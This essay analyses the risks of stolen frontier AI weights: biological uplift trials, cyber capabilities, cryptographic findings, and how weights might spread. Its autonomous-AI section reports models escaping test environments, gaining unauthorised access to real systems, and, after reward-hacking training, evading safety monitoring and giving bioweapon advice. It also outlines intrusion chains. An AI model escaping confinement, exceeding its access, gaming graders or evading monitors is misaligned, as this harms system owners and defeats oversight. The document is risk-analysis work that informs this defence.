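In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples show that someone who knows how to ask can get good guidance, but not how often an untrained person would get it or be able to act on it.

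Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of difficult problems. Participants worked for up to 13 hours on the longest set. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading AI models. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

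A critique on a personal blog, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and 17% with it, so most of their answers were still wrong. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. So the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have, and people with more practice might do better.

Among the AI users, 89.6% also said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous work despite the safeguards. A theft would therefore add less risk, at least for questions like these. If a hosted model already answers them, a thief gains only freedom from monitoring and the answers the model would have withheld.

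### Trials of attack planning

Some trials come closer to an attack by asking people to plan one. In a RAND experiment with models from the summer of 2023, 15 teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's later trials of its own models found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. These results contributed to the company's decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. However, Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten people.

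The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues is one of the few to cover chemical weapons. Its participants planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. For the first three kinds, the study recruited only people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group planned with a search engine and a second with a model. A third group planned without the model and then revised the plans with its help, so that the researchers could measure its help with new plans and with existing plans separately. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

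Raters sometimes scored the AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, a model could therefore write like an expert without measurably improving the overall plan. The researchers tested a pre-release model, and a more capable one might give a different result.

Both studies compared AI with public tools. For weight theft, a comparison with models already in circulation matters more, because it measures what a newly stolen model would add. Reflection, an AI developer, describes a trial of this kind in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether a pre-launch version of its model Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was too small for a statistically significant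 result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, as they would be for a stolen model.

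The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their only instruction was in safety, plus a short course on using AI. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

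Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. On one core task, a basic skill, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

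So few people finished that the main result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the main measure runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the true figure for AI users could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

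Most forecasters had expected a larger effect. The median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it and the rest did not change it.

### Materials, equipment and hands-on skill

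Sceptics say the trial supports an older argument that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also has to buy materials without attracting notice, set up a laboratory, learn the manual work, and turn the product into a weapon. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and laboratories and wanted to kill thousands. Its biological weapons programme failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

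Hong and colleagues' trial removed several of these obstacles by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. About 19 in 20 participants still failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. If the hard part is tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work, a text-based model can offer little help, however much information about biology it can provide.

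Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish routine laboratory skills from expert judgement in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026). A beginner can learn the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills, and that many people already have them. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

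This reply is strongest for people with some training, whom the trial excluded. It explains less well why so many novices failed after eight weeks of practice.

A second analysis of the trial suggests that bad advice was part of the reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by SecureBio and RAND researchers, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on one task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the manual work look like the obstacle.

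But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who entered the manual stage with both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at that stage could have been as high as 41%. The manual stage may be harder than this suggests, because those who chose correctly may also have been the more able participants. Still, much of the failure occurred before manual skill mattered, at a point where a better model could help. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

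Automation might also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, and nobody has shown that a novice could do dangerous work with such a system.

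A model can supply advice more easily than materials. It can tell a user what to buy, but the user still has to get the order past suppliers, some of whom screen for dangerous DNA. This obstacle probably matters more for chemical weapons, because an attacker needs much larger quantities of material. The argument that a stolen model would add little risk is therefore stronger for chemical attacks than for biological ones. It is also stronger for novices than for trained biologists.

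### The zone of ambiguity

When models did badly on biology questions, developers could easily show that they would hardly help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, for the reasons shown in the laboratory trial. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

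Larger trials were meant to settle the matter. Anthropic supported one but found its results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the work was finished. Four new frontier models came out while the participants in Active Site's trial were still in the laboratory. According to METR, that trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, but forecasts of AI progress in biology have often been too low.

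The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiple developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic did the same, but admits that its uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

METR's co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. The post states that this approach works only for reversible decisions, and the theft of weights can't be reversed. A developer that waits for a trial before improving its security may learn how dangerous a model is after someone has copied it.

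The developer can instead include its uncertainty in the calculation. In the invented example, a theft caused $2 billion of expected harm a year when an open-weight model was already available. If the developer thinks its model has a one in five chance of giving that much uplift, and otherwise gives none, the expected harm is $400 million a year. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is then worth $40 million a year, a fifth of what it would be worth if the danger were certain.

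## How the case changes for cyberattacks and autonomous AI

To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, researchers can build a realistic computer network, tell the model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. They can't test a model's help with biological weapons by having people make one, so they rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Premise 1, that some models have dangerous capabilities, is therefore much easier to establish for cyberattacks. The uncertainty is mostly about how much damage the attacks would do and how long the danger would last.

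Premise 1 changes again for autonomous AI, which carries out long tasks with little human direction. A stolen model of this kind could do serious harm even if the person running it didn't intend any.

### What frontier models can do to computer systems

Many cyberattacks use a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to prevent. An exploit is a program or method that uses such a flaw. Until recently, finding serious vulnerabilities in well-tested software took skills that few people had.

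In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all the vulnerabilities without human guidance.

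A real attack usually requires exploiting more than one flaw, because the attacker has to get in, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated small company network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The network had no security monitoring and nobody defending it.

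AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Experts had spent five months building the range and expected it to last for some time.

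AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the hosted models, but they are a good guide to what a thief could do with the weights. A range is a simulation, so success there doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do to a particular bank or hospital. The NCSC still took the result seriously. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

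A model that works alone also depends less on its user. A novice who gets biology advice from a model still has to do the laboratory work, but a novice using a model like GPT-6.2 Astra for a cyberattack might have little to do beyond setting it up. How much the model adds still depends on what else is available. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

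### Project Glasswing and the needs of defenders

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. The plan was for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

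By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it opened a wider programme that security professionals can apply to join, with three levels of access.

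The same ability serves attack and defence because both begin with a search for flaws. Defenders may also need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious or to test whether a repair works. A request to the model may therefore look the same whoever sends it, which is why filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators. In June, Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them.

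Restricting such a model also keeps it from defenders. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, published in June 2026, argued that taking the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous. It said that security teams need AI to repair new and old code faster than their adversaries can attack it, and that Anthropic's Fable model already had protections against offensive use, which were so strict that they had become a joke among security specialists. It also said that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that China's government probably had better models in private.

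This objection applies to limits on customers and has little force against weight security. A developer can let thousands of defenders use a hosted model while keeping its weights secret. Theft would hurt those defenders, because attackers would get the same tool before the defenders had finished their repairs. Broad access and weight security do conflict somewhat, because offering a model through several cloud companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, may create more places to steal it from.

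### Patching, and the systems that cannot be patched quickly

A software flaw stops being useful to an attacker once the people running the software install a fix. Suppose an organisation fixes half of its remaining flaws every h months. The share still open after t months is

share open = (1/2)^(t/h).

Suppose h is one month for a large cloud company and 12 months for a hospital. Six months after defenders start using a new model to look for flaws, the cloud company has fewer than 2% of its original flaws left and the hospital has about 71%. A thief who stole the model at that point would find few of those flaws at the cloud company and most of them at the hospital.

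Patching therefore makes the cyber danger partly temporary, so delaying a theft is useful even if the theft eventually happens. Some danger remains because new software brings new flaws, and a more capable model may find old ones that an earlier model missed. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed the fix.

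With AI models, finding software flaws has also become faster than repairing them. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models like Mythos Preview could find. Many of its partners use the model to write patches, which helps, but someone still has to check that a patch works and get every user to install it.

Hospitals and utilities matter most because their systems are often slow to repair and dangerous when they fail. They may use old equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates, and a hospital can't easily switch off a machine that patients need. Anthropic noted that attacks on individual hospitals can already put lives at risk. It also estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

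The economic damage could be large even without such a disaster. Anthropic roughly estimated that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. If a stolen model raised that by 1%, the added harm would be $5 billion a year. A security measure that lowered the chance of theft by ten percentage points would then be worth $500 million for each year the effect lasted.

### The "limited window" letter and its critics

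On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter on OpenAI's website. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, putting hospitals and water treatment plants at risk, and that defenders had "a limited window" to prepare. The signatories asked organisations to treat the work as urgently as a security incident, and asked governments to pay for help where essential services lacked money or staff. They recommended other protections for systems that can't be patched without interrupting those services. For example, a utility might disconnect an old control system from the internet.

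Many signatories sell AI or security services, so they would benefit if organisations bought more. Their warning is informed, but it is not independent evidence of how much damage to expect.

Several security experts have disputed the most dramatic predictions. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who took the recent AI break-ins seriously but objected to people using them to support "doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because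 Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, persist or escape law enforcement.

These criticisms weaken the August letter less, because its signatories predicted more and better attacks, not a takeover of the internet. They also mostly recommended established controls, such as patching, stronger logins and narrower permissions. The two sides can agree on what organisations should do but disagree about whether enough of them will do it in time.

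Most of Hartman's examples are controls that the company running a model can apply, and someone who stole the weights for malicious use would not apply them. Controls on the victims' own networks would still make a stolen model less useful. But the Zero Energy results, which came out more than two months after Johnson's article, show that a model can get through a network that specialists have hardened with good practices. Ordinary organisations, many of which have not adopted those practices, probably have less protection than they would need for the critics' argument to hold.

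### Cryptographic weaknesses that a stolen model might rediscover

Some weaknesses take much longer to repair than a bug in one program. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed.

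The official warnings differed in tone. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the three bodies jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA described a significant threat and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The companies say their findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, but they have not named the methods that are affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said officials had briefed his company. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography. Experts cited by Geller (2026) in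 *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised upgrading quickly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that they are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both precautions depend on weight security, because someone who stole one of the unreleased models could remove its refusals and have it search again, now knowing that there are flaws to find.

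Outsiders can't judge how easily they would succeed, because the companies have also withheld the exact timelines. If the researchers needed months of expert guidance and enormous computing power, a small group with a few servers would probably fail. If a model found the weaknesses in a few hours, stealing its weights would be almost as useful as stealing the discovery. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that other developers will make them too. In that case, the theft would bring the danger forward by some months or years.

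Even a short head start could matter, because replacing cryptography is slow. A June executive order gave US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems to new cryptography and until 2035 to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what they found, now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can, and better cryptography cannot protect those copies.

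Only those who have stored intercepted messages, mainly intelligence agencies, could use the discovery this way. Criminals would probably gain more from forging the digital signatures that authorise payments. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect Bitcoin's signatures, which use elliptic curves.

### Autonomous AI without a malicious user

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs or sending messages. A thief who wants to do harm could use agents as labour. A gang of five could attempt many break-ins at once, limited mainly by how many chips it had to run the model. This extends the danger of cyberattacks, and it still depends on the thief's intentions. Anthropic also worries that attackers could use misappropriated models to break into its own systems, so one theft might lead to another.

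A reckless developer could cause harm without intending any. For example, a company might buy stolen weights to automate its software work, then give the agents broad permissions and leave them unmonitored because monitoring costs money and slows the work down. The agents may then do the work in ways that nobody approved.

In 2026, models being tested did something similar at companies that take far more precautions. The break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI models that had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later disclosed a fourth. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised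 actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the July incidents happened. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside company had mistakenly left the connection open. When the models saw signs that the systems were real, they may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. They were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. It has since added software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. A reckless operator would have to build something similar, and without it might not notice a break-in.

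These cases are good evidence that poorly supervised agents can enter other people's systems. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use of a stolen model, because the testers had told the models to hack and had reduced their safeguards.

A further experiment by Anthropic is relevant to developers who keep training a stolen model. Developers often train agents on automatically scored practice tasks, some of which have faults that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of these faulty tasks. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

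Another model imitated the systems in these simulations, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in practice. But the faulty tasks were real ones from Anthropic's collection. When the company reviewed its current tasks in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% for cheating, misconfiguration or other faults. A thief with fewer staff and less interest in safety would probably do worse at avoiding such faults.

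It is less clear whether an operator could permanently lose control of a stolen model. In Johnson's account, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, said that people could not unplug a deployed frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that Anthropic's most capable models need extremely expensive machines found almost exclusively in data centres. If Tait is right, an operator who notices a problem can usually stop the model by turning off the chips. This would not undo what the agents had already done or remove any harmful software they had left elsewhere.

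A developer might also use a stolen model to speed up AI research. The model could write code, run experiments and help train a more capable successor, so the theft could still matter after the stolen model itself was outdated. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one, so this danger comes more from other AI companies and states than from terrorists or small gangs.

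Such a developer need not be malicious either. It may only want to catch up with its competitors, but it would soon have more capable models without the safety staff, tests and monitoring that the original developer had built up over years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has cautioned against letting AI systems develop and improve themselves without adequate human supervision (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Some company policies treat automated AI research as a separate capability threshold. Under the nonproliferation rationale, though not the strategic one, the theft of such a model would be dangerous even if the thief were a careless company in a friendly country.

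### Biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities compared

| | Biological | Cyber | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Potentially millions of deaths, because an infection spreads by itself | Large economic losses; deaths if hospitals or utilities fail | From a single break-in to a catastrophe, if AI research leads to models that nobody can control |
| Speed of defence | Months or years to develop and distribute vaccines and treatments | Hours or days for some patches; years for old equipment and cryptography | Fast if the operator notices and turns the model off; unclear if nobody is watching |
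| Value to defenders | High for medical research, but few people need the most dangerous knowledge | Very high, because defenders need the same ability as attackers | High, because agents can also monitor systems and repair flaws |
| Quality of evidence | Several trials with people, including one in a laboratory, but ambiguous results | Strong evidence of ability from direct tests; weaker evidence of total damage | Real incidents and simulations of reckless behaviour; mostly argument about AI research |

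The evidence is strongest for cyber capabilities, but the worst plausible harm is greater for biological and autonomous capabilities. A developer that tightened security only after clear proof of danger would therefore respond to hacking ability first, and might respond too late to a model that could help start a pandemic or run an AI laboratory by itself.

Weight security is most valuable against cyberattacks in the first months after a model's development, while defenders are using the model to repair flaws. But help with making a pathogen could remain dangerous for many years, so a developer may have to protect an old model's weights long after customers have moved on to newer ones. Anyone who steals a general-purpose model's weights gets both abilities.

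## Who would end up using stolen weights

Premise 4 of the nonproliferation argument is that some of those who obtain stolen weights would cause a catastrophe. Its main difficulty is that those best able to steal a frontier model are not those most likely to commit mass murder with it. Terrorist groups have rarely shown the skill to steal from a well-defended technology company. The leading cyber powers probably have that skill, but states are usually easier to deter from mass attacks than a small group whose members hide or expect to die. Other states can strike a government's territory and economy in return, and an epidemic it started could reach its own people.

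The person who steals the weights may thus not be the one who uses them, and the premise holds only if the weights can reach the user somehow. Criminals might steal the weights and use them directly, or an insider might take them for money or a cause. A thief might sell the weights, publish them or give them to an allied armed group. A state might steal them for its own purposes and then lose them. Reckless developers, who could do harm without intending it, might get a copy in any of these ways.

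Security assessments have put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, according to a Financial Times report cited in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). At that level a state is the most plausible thief, so the spread of dangerous capabilities would depend heavily on what happened to the weights after the theft.

### The record of known thefts

The second International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023 after Meta had given them to outside researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's early customers posted a compressed copy of an older Mistral model online.

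One incident since then comes close. In October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and no public evidence shows that the intruders took a model they could run. By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights.

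This record is only moderately reassuring, because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties. Early findings can also be wrong. Fireworks first reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, as 林 (2026) notes in *警惕AI資安風險：Fireworks AI資料外洩波及模型權重與訓練資料*, but corrected this about a month later.

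### Criminals and insiders

A direct theft by criminals could end in catastrophe only if they broke in, copied terabytes of data before anyone stopped the transfer, got the model running, and wanted to do something far more destructive than fraud.

Breaking in is becoming easier. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron got from a flaw in image-processing software to an internal OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours. They took over the server of OpenAI's community forum, then used a fault in the company's login system to enter an employee's account, which was connected to the repository. They had found the image-processing flaw with Claude Opus 4.8 but could not get a reliable exploit from that model. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they used it to get a reliable exploit overnight.

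The case shows how far three people with a commercial AI model can get, but not that a gang could have stolen a frontier model. The researchers were skilled professionals who deliberately avoided sensitive information, and a company wouldn't normally keep a frontier model's weights in a code repository. Anthropic now thinks that AI lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026). If that is right, RAND's attacker classes, which measure strength partly in people and months, underrate small groups, and the people feared as users of stolen weights are becoming more able to steal them.

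The larger obstacle on this path is that a criminal gang has little motive to carry out a mass-casualty attack. The attack would earn the gang nothing and make it a target for police worldwide. A gang that stole a frontier model would more likely use it for extortion or sell it.

Insiders can avoid many of the defences that keep outsiders away. An employee stealing weights would need access to them, a way to copy them past internal controls, and either a plan for using them or someone to give them to. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a notes program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. A US jury convicted him in January 2026. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer with a grievance against his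 employer, gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing material about them in 2017.

Neither man used what he took to attack anyone, but an insider may have sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, sent them, although a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. There is no public example of an AI company's employee giving weights to terrorists, but recruiting or bribing an employee is probably the most realistic way for a small violent group to get a closed model without relying on someone else's theft.

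### Sale

Selling stolen weights requires a thief who wants money, a buyer who can pay, and some trust between them. Criminals already trade in access to hosted models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes Google's research on "LLMJacking", in which hackers use a company's stolen credentials to run AI models at its expense. The charges have exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

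The same sellers could deal in stolen weights. But ordinary criminals may see little reason to steal them, since hijacked access requires no chips and the victim pays for the computing. Weights would appeal mainly to buyers who need a model without the provider's filters and monitoring. Sellers would do better to rent out access to a model stripped of its safeguards than to sell the file, because any customer could copy the file and become a competitor. The renters would then depend on servers that the police might find and shut down.

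The closest precedent from weapons proliferation is the network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium centrifuges from a European enrichment project in the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so one insider's theft eventually helped four countries. All of its confirmed customers were governments rather than terrorist groups.

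### Transfer to a proxy

A state might also give a stolen model to an armed group it supports. It would have to trust the group to follow its wishes and expect that nobody could trace the help. States often give proxies conventional weapons, such as the missiles and drones Iran has supplied to the Houthis in Yemen. No state is confirmed to have given a terrorist group a nuclear or biological weapon, probably because the state would lose control of the weapon and still risk retaliation.

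UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) calls on governments to affirm that this duty extends to AI that could help make such weapons.

Deterrence may work less well for weights than for warheads. Investigators can sometimes trace nuclear material to its source, but a virus carries no sign of which model advised the person who made it. A group might even make an attack look as if it came from another country. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* suggests a communication channel between the United States and China partly for this reason. In a reply, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian adds that models, talent and tools move between states and non-state groups.

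State hackers who steal a model for a government could also keep a private copy for themselves, without any official's approval. Security companies report that members of the Chinese group APT41 have spied for the state and also robbed video-game companies for their own profit.

### The Shadow Brokers and leaks from a state

A state that stole weights would probably try to keep them secret, but it might fail. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had hacking tools belonging to the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency. It tried to auction them, attracted few bids and eventually gave many of them away. Its April 2017 release included EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that let malicious software spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

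Four weeks later, a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files for ransom and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. In June, NotPetya, which combined EternalBlue with other methods, spread from Ukrainian accounting software and wiped data at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. A White House assessment put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

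This is good evidence that even a leading intelligence agency can lose its most sensitive tools, and that people with no known part in the theft may then use them to cause damage. It is weaker evidence that such tools reach terrorists, since the governments blamed other states for both attacks. The attacks also count against the idea that states are easy to deter, because both worms spread indiscriminately.

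Weights differ from exploits in ways that could make a leak more or less dangerous. EternalBlue was a small program, ready to use, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes and needs a rack or more of chips to run. Using an exploit can also expose it to the target, who may then copy it. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group had used versions of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared, possibly after capturing them during an attack. A state, by contrast, can use a model for years without sending the weights to anyone.

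Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the exploit leaked, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Organisations that installed the patch had a defence against the exploit. No patch can remove a leaked model's abilities, and a state that stole the weights and then lost them would be unlikely to warn anyone.

### Publication

A single person with a copy of the weights and a reason to post them can make them public, as the LLaMA leak showed. That person might believe AI should be open, hold a grudge, want attention, or have tried and failed to sell the weights, as the Shadow Brokers did with their stolen files. Once the weights are on file-sharing networks, a hostile group can get them without a contact, a seller's trust or much money, though it still needs chips or someone willing to run the model for it.

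### What terrorists have sought from AI

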